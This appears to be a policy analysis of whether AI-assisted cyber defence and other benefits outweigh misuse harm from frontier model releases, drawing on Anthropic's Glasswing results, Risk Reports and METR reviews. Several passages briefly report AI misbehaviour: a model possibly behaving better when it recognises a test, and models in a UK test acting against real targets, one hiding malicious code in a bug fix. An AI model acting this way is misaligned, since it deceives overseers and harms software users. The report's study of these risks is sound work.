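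Fixes seem to come faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic credits much of this speed to companies repairing their own software instead of sending reports to volunteers. Careful checking may also help. Cornelißen's small scanning project verifies every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 programs, though working at this scale is much easier.

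The Claude Security result also weakens the case that hardening requires access to the most dangerous models. Customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, so Glasswing's partners might have fixed some of their flaws without Mythos Preview, and any such fixes don't count towards its D. Mozilla's results are better evidence of what the stronger model added. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox using Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. It may have searched harder the second time, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

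Using models to write the patches could clear some of the backlog, and many partners now do this. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that the security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that AI-written fixes can introduce new risks. Human review catches some of those mistakes but brings back the delay. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which may help volunteer projects more than a large number of additional reports would.

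#### Installing fixes and preventing attacks

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix. It warns that this doesn't guarantee wide installation, and it publishes no figure for installation. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's 271 fixes probably reached most users quickly. Getting a fix to users is harder for wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack on a wolfSSL flaw that would have let a criminal forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the library, but each manufacturer that builds it into a router or a camera has to issue its own update, and many owners never install one.

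The only prevented crime in Anthropic's May update was an attempted fraud at a partner bank. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to obtain a $1.5 million transfer, and Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop it. The bank might have caught the fraud another way. Still, the case shows that defenders can benefit from a model without patching any software, and a count of patches will miss those benefits.

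Security expert Bruce Schneier complained after the May update that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly addresses the second complaint. For each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that it could not later match to a different description, and reveals the description once the maintainer has had time to respond. But the ledger excludes partners' findings in their own products, which make up most of the total.

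### What attackers have done meanwhile

Garrity has tracked 442 CVE entries that he can attribute to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. One flaw was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let a stranger read the site's database. The other let attackers forge login sessions on Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing server.

At the historical exploitation rate of 5 to 6% that Just Security reported, attackers would eventually exploit 22 to 27 of the 442 vulnerabilities. The count so far is two. Someone who favours the hardening claim could attribute the difference to prompt patching. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, in which case patching them prevented little. The count may also be low because many of the entries are only weeks or months old, too recent to judge, and because investigators don't notice every attack.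 All three explanations fit the data, and to tell them apart researchers would need to know how many vulnerable machines remained online and whether anyone was trying to break into them.

Investigators have documented at least some AI-assisted intrusions. In late May, the security company Sysdig described attackers who broke in through a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, and then used an AI agent to continue the attack. The flaw let outsiders run code without logging in. According to HaystackID, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, so the victims had about a month's warning. Discovering the flaw didn't require a new flaw-finding model, and AI helped the attackers only after they had broken in. Earlier patching would have stopped the attack, but discovering more flaws would have made no difference.

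Delays of more than a month are common. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If a maintainer writes a fix in two weeks and an organisation then takes three months to install it, halving the writing time shortens the total exposure by about 7%, while halving the installation time shortens it by more than 40%. Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson, and said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches into use.

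Power grids and water systems are even harder to patch, since operators may have to stop a machine to update it, and some equipment is too old to update. Anthropic launched a programme for such operators in October but admitted that their systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. Patching a flaw also does not remove intruders who have already used it to get in. In announcing the programme, Anthropic (2026) said that state-backed adversaries had spent years gaining footholds in these systems.

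Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September report on malicious operations that the company detected and disrupted over eight months. Such reports can show that people misuse a model and how they do it, but they are a poor basis for estimating M because they omit attackers the developer failed to notice. They also can't cover people running an open-weight model on their own machines.

Attackers have also been getting better tools sooner than Anthropic expected. On 2 June, it predicted that many other companies would have models in the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, GLM-5.3 was available for download. It was close to the leading closed models at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. Its release gave partners less time to patch before others had a comparable tool for finding flaws, though it doesn't establish that attacks have risen.

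### The general release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, about two months after the start of Glasswing. The release is not strong evidence for the hardening claim, because Anthropic did not wait until defenders had fixed most of the flaws they found. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, and the company's condition for general release was something other than completed hardening.

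In May the company wrote that it had not released such models to the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. On 2 June it said again that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which it had yet to develop. It was already telling partners that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools, so it can't have thought that hardening was nearly finished.

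Anthropic's later *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) fits this reading, since it says that the company's generally available models, including Fable 5.1, have safeguards that "block most cyber work". The case for the general release is therefore that safeguards keep M low, and it could succeed even if nobody had patched any software.

Blocking cyber work also makes the public version less useful to defenders. In the earlier example, a general release had M = 100 and D = 40. If safeguards stopped 95% of the misuse and 90% of the defensive work, M would fall to 5 and D to 4. The residual harm would drop from 60 to 1, but the strong hardening claim would still be false. Anthropic can credit the partners' patches to the restricted release of Mythos, but it can't count them again in favour of Fable.

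The published test results for the safeguards concern a different model, Opus 5.5. According to The Hacker News, it refused or blocked all 50 cyber tasks at the first prompt when users had no vetted access. For users with the basic level of vetted access, safeguards blocked 46 tasks. At the next level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. So the protection was strong against direct requests from the public, but at the higher level it depended almost entirely on choosing trustworthy users. Blocking a first prompt doesn't show what a patient attacker could achieve by disguising a task or splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

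A US directive interrupted Fable 5's availability by forcing Anthropic to disable it worldwide, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Fable 5.1 was on general release by October. The shutdown is not evidence for or against the claim that hardening outpaces misuse.

### Which claim the evidence supports

The weak hardening claim is almost certainly true of Glasswing. Partners and maintainers have fixed hundreds of real flaws in important software, at least one bank stopped a large fraud, and very likely at least one of the patches has prevented a break-in. The size of D is still very uncertain. Anthropic wrote in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

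The strong claim is plausible for the restricted release. Giving access to about 200 vetted organisations probably adds little misuse, so preventing a modest number of attacks would outweigh it. However, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos, and a single serious attack by such a group could cancel many small gains. Glasswing provides almost no support for the claim in the case of a general release without cyber safeguards, because its results come from organisations that had access without a general release.

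Collecting better data on patch installation would be the easiest improvement. Anthropic could work with maintainers to estimate, for a sample of the flaws it has found, what share of machines still run the vulnerable version after 30, 90 and 180 days. Security companies could set up decoy machines with the same flaws and record how often attackers try to exploit them. Together, these figures would show whether patches are reaching the machines that attackers want to break into.

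They would still leave out what attackers would have known without Anthropic's help. An attacker who learns of a flaw by studying its patch might never have found it otherwise, and blocking that attack only removes a danger that the patch created. The dated hashes in Anthropic's ledger could help show how often others would have found the flaws anyway. If other researchers report a flaw after Anthropic has recorded it but before anyone has published a fix, they probably found it independently. If that happens to 30% of the flaws within a year, early patching is probably stopping many attacks. At 1%, most of the flaws might have stayed hidden, and publishing the fixes may have endangered people who were slow to install them.

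Wider access would be easier to evaluate if developers introduced it in random order. Suppose 22,000 organisations qualify for a vetted programme that can admit only half of them at first. A developer could choose the first half by lottery and have an insurer or a government agency compare break-ins between the two groups over the next six months. The groups would be large enough to detect the fall from 2% to 1.5% in the earlier example. The comparison would also show how much direct access helps ordinary defenders, on whom the argument for wider release depends.

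The lottery would measure D but not M. To measure M, investigators would have to establish after each serious break-in whether the attackers had used an AI model, which one, and whether they could have succeeded without it. If the model ran on its developer's own service, the developer can help by searching its logs. With downloaded weights there are no such logs, so investigators would have to rely on whatever traces the attackers left on the victim's machines.

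## Whether benefits outweigh the remaining harm

If defensive use doesn't cancel the harm from a general release, the case for that release depends on the model's other benefits (B). Researchers have measured what AI does for patients, students and the economy, sometimes in large randomised trials. Developers can rarely use these results directly, because most compare AI with no AI. A release decision depends on how much benefit a new model adds beyond the models people already have.

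### What the offset claim needs

In the earlier table of release options, residual harm was −25 units for a restricted release and 60 for a general release. To justify the general release, a developer must show that its other benefits exceed those of the restricted release by more than 85 units. Suppose people would get 1,000 units of benefit a year from AI if the new model were available to everyone, but older models already supply 900 of those units. The new model adds 100, and a restricted release would deliver 20 of them. General release therefore adds only 80 units beyond restricted release, which is not enough to justify it, even though the developer can truthfully say that AI brings people 1,000.

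For an open-weight release, the developer also has to show what people gain from having the weights. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open-source models. Open models have recently made large gains on low-cost services that route requests to many models, though those services' customers tend to be sophisticated. Given the low use among consumers, a developer can't assume that an open-weight release will bring most of the benefits people get from AI. The benefit could still be large, since a few hospitals running a model offline might gain a great deal.

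The developer should also know who benefits, partly because the victims of misuse may receive neither benefits nor compensation. A dollar total can hide this. In such a total, $1 million saved by a software company counts the same as $1 million saved by a rural clinic, though most people would think the clinic's saving matters more.

Finally, the estimate of residual harm has to be in terms that can be compared with the benefits. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates most of the company's catastrophic risks "very low" or "very low but not negligible". A note explains that the company sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. Ratings in words are adequate for ranking dangers, but they can't be subtracted from a benefit measured in dollars, such as $2 billion.

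### What the benefit studies measured

#### Breast cancer screening

One of the strongest studies is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* The trial randomly assigned the women to screening by radiologists using AI or to screening in which two radiologists read each mammogram without it. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

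Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily save lives, because some would never have made the patient ill. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better guide to whether AI catches the dangerous ones. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial tested a specialised system for reading mammograms, so it is not evidence about the benefits of releasing a general model. A hospital can buy the screening system whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI releases a new model. If anything, the result slightly weakens the case for releasing general models, because a specialised tool can supply some of AI's medical benefits with much less potential for misuse. The trial would support releasing a general model if researchers had needed that model to build the screening system.

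#### AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...*, Google DeepMind (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained the most.

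In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university, involving 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied the learning site Khan Academy in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They found that it produced small gains with an AI tutor, similar to those it produces without one. Students seldom used the tutor.

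These trials at least tested general-purpose technology, but each combined a product with a way of teaching. The Gemini tutor might have done little in Sierra Leone if teachers hadn't led the sessions, and the university students might have learned more if their tutor had refused to do their work for them. The Tennessee trial comes closest to isolating the AI's effect, which was almost zero. None of the trials measures how much better a new model teaches than last year's model, which a developer would need to know before counting better teaching as a benefit of the new release.

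They do show that the balance of uses can decide whether B is positive. Suppose a release leads one million students to use a tutor as the Sierra Leone students did and two million to use one as the university students did. If test scores and course grades were comparable, the average effect would be (0.26 − 2 × 0.37) ÷ 3, a loss of 0.16 standard deviations. A developer who cited only the Sierra Leone trial would then be claiming a benefit when the release had left students worse off on average.

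#### The US economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated how much building AI data centres has raised US output. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate data-centre investment rising above its 2015–2022 trend. The extra spending reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6%. In today's US economy, those increases are worth roughly $100 billion and $200 billion a year.

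These figures are a poor choice for B, even though $100 billion would exceed almost any estimate of the ordinary cybercrime that one model adds. Furman left productivity gains from AI out of the simulation, so its result would be the same if the data centres were built and then stood idle. The estimate measures the effect of spending on AI, and that spending is a cost as much as a benefit. It also covers every company's data centres, and delaying one model by six months would probably change their construction very little.

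Productivity is closer to the kind of benefit the offset claim requires. Furman sees early signs that AI is raising it but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June, likewise find only a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, but they expect large, lasting gains later. A developer can reasonably argue that the main benefits of its best models are still to come, but B is then a forecast, like the estimate of harm.

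AI's economic gains and costs can also fall unevenly. Furman attributes about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch to seven companies. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from the AI industry has raised the prices of some goods, such as memory chips, enough to add to overall inflation. People who own no shares and never use AI therefore pay higher prices too.

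#### A design that could measure a new model's benefits

Anthropic has used a more suitable design, but to measure danger rather than benefits. Its February report describes an experiment in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4 therefore raised the average score by 38 points over the internet alone but by only 21 over Sonnet 4. Both differences are uncertain because the experiment was small.

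A developer could run the same comparison on useful tasks, such as diagnosing rare diseases or planning repairs to a water system. If people could already use the older model, the 21-point gain would be the relevant one for B. Anthropic warns that the weapons scores are hard to translate into help with a real project lasting months, and scores on useful tasks would have the same problem. But the problem might be easier to solve when testing benefits, because researchers can safely follow doctors and engineers through real work.

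### A rare catastrophe

When the worst outcome is rare and extremely costly, measuring benefits better may not settle whether they outweigh the remaining harm. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a general release brings $2 billion a year in benefits, causes no ordinary harm after defensive use, and adds a small yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

| Added chance per year | Expected loss per year | Benefit minus expected loss |
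|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The release satisfies the offset claim if the added chance of a catastrophe is below 0.2% a year, because 0.2% of $1 trillion is $2 billion. Developers replace their models within months, which is far too short a time for experience to show whether the chance is that low. Even if it were 1% a year, the probability of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90%, so ten such years would hardly distinguish a dangerous release from a safe one. Ruling out a 1% chance with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

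A best guess is not enough either. If a developer thinks the chance is probably 0.1% but gives a probability of p to its being 1%, the expected loss is 1 + 9p billion dollars, which exceeds the benefit once p is greater than one in nine. The developer would have to be about 89% sure that the chance is 0.1% rather than 1% for the release to pass. If it thought all three chances in the table equally likely, the expected loss would be $3.7 billion and the release would fail, even though two of the three rows pass.

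Real estimates can be even less precise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reviews Anthropic's August estimate of the odds of a catastrophe from a new kind of biological weapon. Anthropic put the chance that a given group would try to build one at 1–10%, the chance of success at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. The first two ranges each span a factor of 10 and the last a factor of 4, so their product spans a factor of 400, as does the overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The blogger thinks several inputs are too low and that the true risk could be above that range.

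Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion, not counting the 7 to 13 million excess deaths. A catastrophe that cost as much would have an expected cost of about $69 million a year at the low end of the August range and $28 billion at the high end, if both ends refer to a decade. Only the risk that the model adds is relevant to a release decision. If one release were responsible for a tenth of the total risk, the expected loss would be between $7 million and $2.8 billion a year, so a $2 billion benefit could be nearly 300 times the expected loss or less than it. Better evidence about the probability would help with such a decision far more than surveying more customers, as would safeguards that made even the high estimate acceptable.

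Estimates of harm can also be wrong because the safeguards don't work as the developer thinks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filter coverage that lasted eleven months. According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded that other gaps like it were the main worry. Any estimate of M that assumed the filters covered all traffic would have been too low during those months, even if every test of the filters had been accurate.

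### Who checks the comparison

A developer has an interest in finding that its own benefits exceed its harms, so an outside check would be valuable. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers of a Risk Report to cover:

- whether it contains enough information to assess the risks;
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are;
- whether they disagree with any key claims, and why;
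- how Anthropic could reduce the risks further.

Reviewers must also evaluate the company's redactions. A reviewer could use the second or third topic to challenge the claim that benefits justify the risks. In a full review, at least one reviewer must receive each section of the report. But no topic requires an opinion on the size of the benefits, who receives them, or how much of them comes from a particular release.

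The policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has redacted information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

METR has nevertheless reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments this year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the danger that AI systems inside important organisations might act against human interests. Three other reviews cover sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the two Risk Report sections on automated research.

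| Review | Did METR agree with the risk rating? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak, and the model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| METR on automated research, February | Yes, very low | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, August | Yes as a best guess, low | The rating was credible mainly because the models had limited abilities |
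| METR on automated research, August | Yes, low | The models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

All four reviews are about risk, and none covers the part of a Risk Report where Anthropic weighs benefits. No outside body appears to have published a review of any developer's estimate of its model's benefits. Outside researchers have tested particular uses, as in the tutoring trials, and the blogger thezvi commented on the benefits section of the August report. Thezvi saw some merit in Anthropic's case but thought the company "cannot be objective about this". Neither the researchers nor thezvi checked whether the benefits of a release exceed its remaining harm.

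In its February report, Anthropic listed benefits of being a frontier company, with examples, but didn't quantify them. It still concluded that its AI development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test". A reviewer could ask whether the examples are true, but can't check the cost-benefit calculation because Anthropic hasn't published one.

METR's work on the February section about automated research suggests the kinds of faults a review of benefits could find. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A developer's survey of how much time its customers save could have the same faults, and customers who found the model useless may be the least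 likely to answer.

Even risk reviewers have limited access to evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. By November METR had much more access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the evidence for benefits, such as hospital results and school grades, would be less useful to a rival, so Anthropic could probably publish more of it once it had protected people's privacy.

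Outside evaluation is expanding, but it still focuses mostly on risk. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It wants evaluators to share conclusions about the risks of building its models. That is a sensible priority while the risks are so uncertain. Checking benefits would take different people, such as health economists and education researchers, and they would need to know what the model's users used before it.

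### Deciding without a full set of numbers

A developer can reply that public bodies make important decisions without calculating everything. Governments fund basic research without knowing what it will discover, and parliaments protect historic buildings without agreeing on what a cathedral is worth. Waiting for a precise estimate of a model's benefits means choosing to delay them. Such an estimate can also mislead, because a developer might multiply three guesses together and present the result as a measurement.

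This is a good reply to anyone who demands exact figures. But a minister who misjudges the value of a research programme answers to voters and can lose office, while a developer profits from deciding to sell its own model. People who bear the risk have more reason to ask a developer for its reasoning than for a precise total.

Even without good estimates, a developer can say what would change its decision. In the trillion-dollar example, it could say that it believes the benefits are worth at least $2 billion a year and the added chance of catastrophe is well below 0.2%, and then give its evidence for both. A critic who thinks the chance is 0.5% would then know which estimate to dispute. If the developer says only that the benefits justify the risks, two critics might reject the claim for opposite reasons, and the developer would not be able to answer either of them.

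Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She notes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the danger that more capable AI will try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk in a form that outsiders can test. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure, but that is a poor substitute for knowing why the company thinks the danger is small.

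A developer should also explain why its conclusion stays the same when new evidence arrives. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" in February and the broader risk from misalignment "low" in August, which is a higher level of risk. Both times, it concluded that the benefits of its AI development outweighed the risks. Both conclusions could be right, since the benefits may have grown or may already have exceeded the risks by a wide margin. But because Anthropic didn't quantify the benefits or the risks, readers can't tell how much worse the risk would have to get to change its conclusion.

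Even a rough estimate of benefits could affect decisions about biology filters. In February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every use of its models that might help experts create new biological weapons. It worried about slowing useful research and was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. With the more capable Mythos 5, it imposed what thezvi calls "draconian classifiers on everything biological". The change may well have been right, because the newer model was more dangerous. To estimate how much useful research the filters hinder, Anthropic could ask biologists to judge how many of a random sample of blocked requests came from ordinary research, then check how many of those researchers got the help they needed from another model.

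## How release arguments move from one claim to the other

Arguments for releasing a model can use a true statement about one kind of benefit to support a conclusion that depends on another kind. This is rarely an attempt to mislead. Even the writer can miss the shift, because "benefit" can mean a failed attack or a cheaper product, and "defenders" can mean fifty vetted companies or anyone who downloads a file. Several published documents contain this shift, though some instances are harmless on a fair reading, and in a few places the writers noticed the problem and guarded against it.

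### Counting the same defence twice

The general release with M = 100, D = 40 and B = 50 fails the offset claim by 10 units. A developer can calculate this by either subtracting the 40 units of prevented harm from the harm or adding them to the benefits, but can't do both.

| Where the developer puts the 40 | Benefits | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts it from the harm | 50 | 60 | −10 |
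| Adds it to the benefits | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Does both | 90 | 60 | +30 |

In the last row, a release that leaves the world 10 units worse off appears to leave it 30 units better off.

The correct test is B + D > M, but double counting turns it into B + 2D > M. If M = 100 and D = 40, the other benefits (B) should have to exceed 60 units, but the faulty test requires only that they exceed 20. A release with B between 20 and 60 therefore wrongly passes. This gap equals D, so the error is largest for the models that help defenders most. Double counting also doubles the effect of optimism about D, so a developer who overestimates D by 10 units raises the balance by 20.

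Developers can also label prevented harm as another kind of benefit, or count it twice. Suppose hospitals tell a developer that its model saved them $10 million by avoiding computer outages. If criminals would have caused those outages, the $10 million is prevented harm, although the developer may well record it as a productivity gain. If the hospitals' insurer then cuts their premiums because break-ins have become rarer, adding the savings on premiums would mostly count the same prevented harm again.

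### Defence in the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In the open-weight framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues discuss defence at several points. They list it as a benefit of open weights and as part of societal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their risk thresholds depend on this resilience, where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. The more harm a society can absorb, the more capable a model can be before it crosses a threshold.

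A risk limit and a cost-benefit comparison are separate tests, so using prevented harm, D, once in each is not necessarily an error. If the limit on residual harm is 60 units, the release in the example just passes, because 100 − 40 = 60. The developer then moves to the cost-benefit comparison, in which Tse and colleagues say it should "weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit".

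The answer now depends on what "added risk" means. If it means the 100 units before any defensive use, the developer may count defence as a benefit, and the release fails because the benefits total only 90. If it means the 60 units left after defensive use, the developer must exclude defence from the benefits, and the release fails because they total only 50. But a developer could easily count defence twice by carrying over the 60 from the first test, using the full list of benefits from the framework's opening chapter, and approving the release because 90 exceeds 60.

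Two passages from Tse and colleagues suggest a reading that counts each attack the release helps to stop only once. They say that an open-weight model's residual risk depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training by other people. Safety training is a safeguard on the model, so their residual risk seems closer to M than to M − D, and defence can then count as a benefit. They also judge resilience "at the time of release", which would leave out any defences that people later build with the model.

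However, they also write that open-weight releases "can strengthen societal resilience", which seems to bring the later defences back into the threshold. The text therefore allows a double count but doesn't require one. A sentence stating whether added risk is measured before or after accounting for defensive use would settle this.

A less obvious overlap is possible within the thresholds themselves. Tse and colleagues suggest that "community-driven threat identification" might allow developers to raise capability thresholds over time. They make this point when discussing who might misuse a model, which they treat separately from resilience. If the same volunteers use a model to spot threats and then help repair the software, a developer might count their work under both factors. The residual harm in the example would then appear to be 100 − 80 = 20 units, well below the limit of 60. The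 framework calls for a holistic judgement of all four factors, which is understandable when nobody has good numbers for any of them, but this makes such double counting hard for an outsider to find.

### The benefits sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports

#### February 2026

Anthropic's first Risk Report covers all of the company's activities, so Anthropic had good reason to discuss the company's benefits in it. Anthropic also tried to list only its own "differential impacts", leaving out whatever the rest of the industry would have provided anyway. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the company should keep operating, but its examples are of very different kinds.

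| Example from the February report | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists used in 28 days | Other benefits (B) |
| Published methods for resisting theft of model weights and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards | Misuse harm (M), at Anthropic and at any company that copies the methods |
| Advice to policymakers, and support for the California AI law SB 53 | Harm from the whole industry |

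The second row could also involve double counting, in this case of safeguards. Anthropic already relies on its filters against jailbreaks when it rates the risk that people will use its models to make known biological weapons, so it can't credit them again for making its own models safer. On a fair reading, the report avoids this problem, because Anthropic describes the benefit as "developing, de-risking and then exporting" such practices. Harm averted at another company isn't part of Anthropic's own rating, so it can count as a benefit.

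Such exports are hard to value, though. Anthropic says that some of its alignment methods are "now widely used" and that Clio, its system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy, has inspired similar work elsewhere. It doesn't estimate how much harm this has prevented, or how much of the work other researchers would have done anyway.

Anthropic also treats its good and bad effects on other developers differently. Just before the benefits section, it admits that it may be speeding up competitors whose models lack comparable safeguards. Competitors can train on its models' answers, infer how it achieved an improvement, or raise more money because it has shown that AI sells. Anthropic gives arguments in both directions and is unsure whether faster development raises or lowers overall risk, so it treats the issue as a caveat to its low risk ratings. The effect of passing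 its safety practices on to other developers is also uncertain, but Anthropic lists it among the benefits. A company that counts only its good influence when both are uncertain will probably reach a favourable conclusion.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had said it wanted the benefits "of our models" to exceed their costs. In two sentences of the report, it concludes that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test "by keeping our company in position" to do things that could be beneficial. These are different claims. A model might do more harm than good while its sales pay for valuable safety research, or it might be beneficial while the research is useless.

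Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for keeping its February section on benefits brief. It had rated all the catastrophic risks as low, so modest benefits might have been enough to offset them, and it said the section might have to become more "load-bearing" if the risks rose. But the section is a weak source for anyone arguing about a particular release, because most of the benefits it describes would remain if Anthropic held back one model for six months.

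#### August 2026

In the August report, Anthropic again concluded that its AI development passed the test. According to thezvi, the benefits section begins with Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, which included Project Glasswing and a long delay before general release. It then covers the company's support for safety laws, its refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its publication of information about risks. Of the eleven entries in thezvi's summary, only the one on beneficial deployments is clearly about what people gain by using the models. The rest mostly concern good conduct or lower risk, and the summary doesn't quantify any of them. On the risk side, Anthropic spends more than sixty pages on misaligned AI alone, with eight numbered claims and a discussion of how its reasoning might be wrong.

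Cyber misuse gets no such treatment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a security blog, points out that Anthropic's report has no chapter on cyberattacks and gives them no rating or threshold. Thezvi also finds the exclusion odd. Protection against cyberattacks therefore appears as a benefit, but nobody has to weigh it against the cyberattacks that the same models might enable. Here D is counted only once, but M is missing. For the general release in the example, a developer would be comparing 90 units of benefit with no cyber harm.

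Leaving out M matters less for Glasswing because it was a restricted release. In the earlier table of options, such a release had D = 30 and M = 5, so leaving out M would omit only 5 units and wouldn't change the result. The omission would be serious if someone used Glasswing's results to argue for a general release, where M could be far larger.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* refers to a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its assessment of cyber risks. Cyber incidents also affected another rating in the August report. Ai.rud.is describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute removed the normal safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave it internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious incident, a model tried to hide malicious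 code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project.

Mainly because of this test, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. But that rating covers only what an AI might do without being asked, so it leaves out a criminal who asks for the same attack. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor lasted about two weeks. Anthropic discussed it in its chapter on biological and chemical weapons, although the model was best known for hacking.

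Treating the delay itself as a benefit is a separate problem, because the benefit depends on what the delay is compared with. Holding back Mythos Preview presumably averted harm compared with releasing it to everyone in April, but not compared with never having built it. Delaying a release can be the right decision without the averted harm counting as a benefit of building the model. Anthropic could reply that a less careful company would soon have built a similar model and released it at once, so Anthropic's example made a difference. That may be true, but the size of the benefit would then depend on what other companies would have done, and estimating it would require evidence about those companies.

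### Other common shifts

#### From flaws found to harm prevented

In the foreword to its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws "before attackers could exploit them". That figure counts discoveries, so it doesn't show whether attackers could already exploit the flaws. Read charitably, the quoted phrase means that no attacker was known to have used these flaws when defenders found them. But attackers may already have known about some of them, and a flaw stays open after someone finds it. Maintainers had released fixes for only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November.

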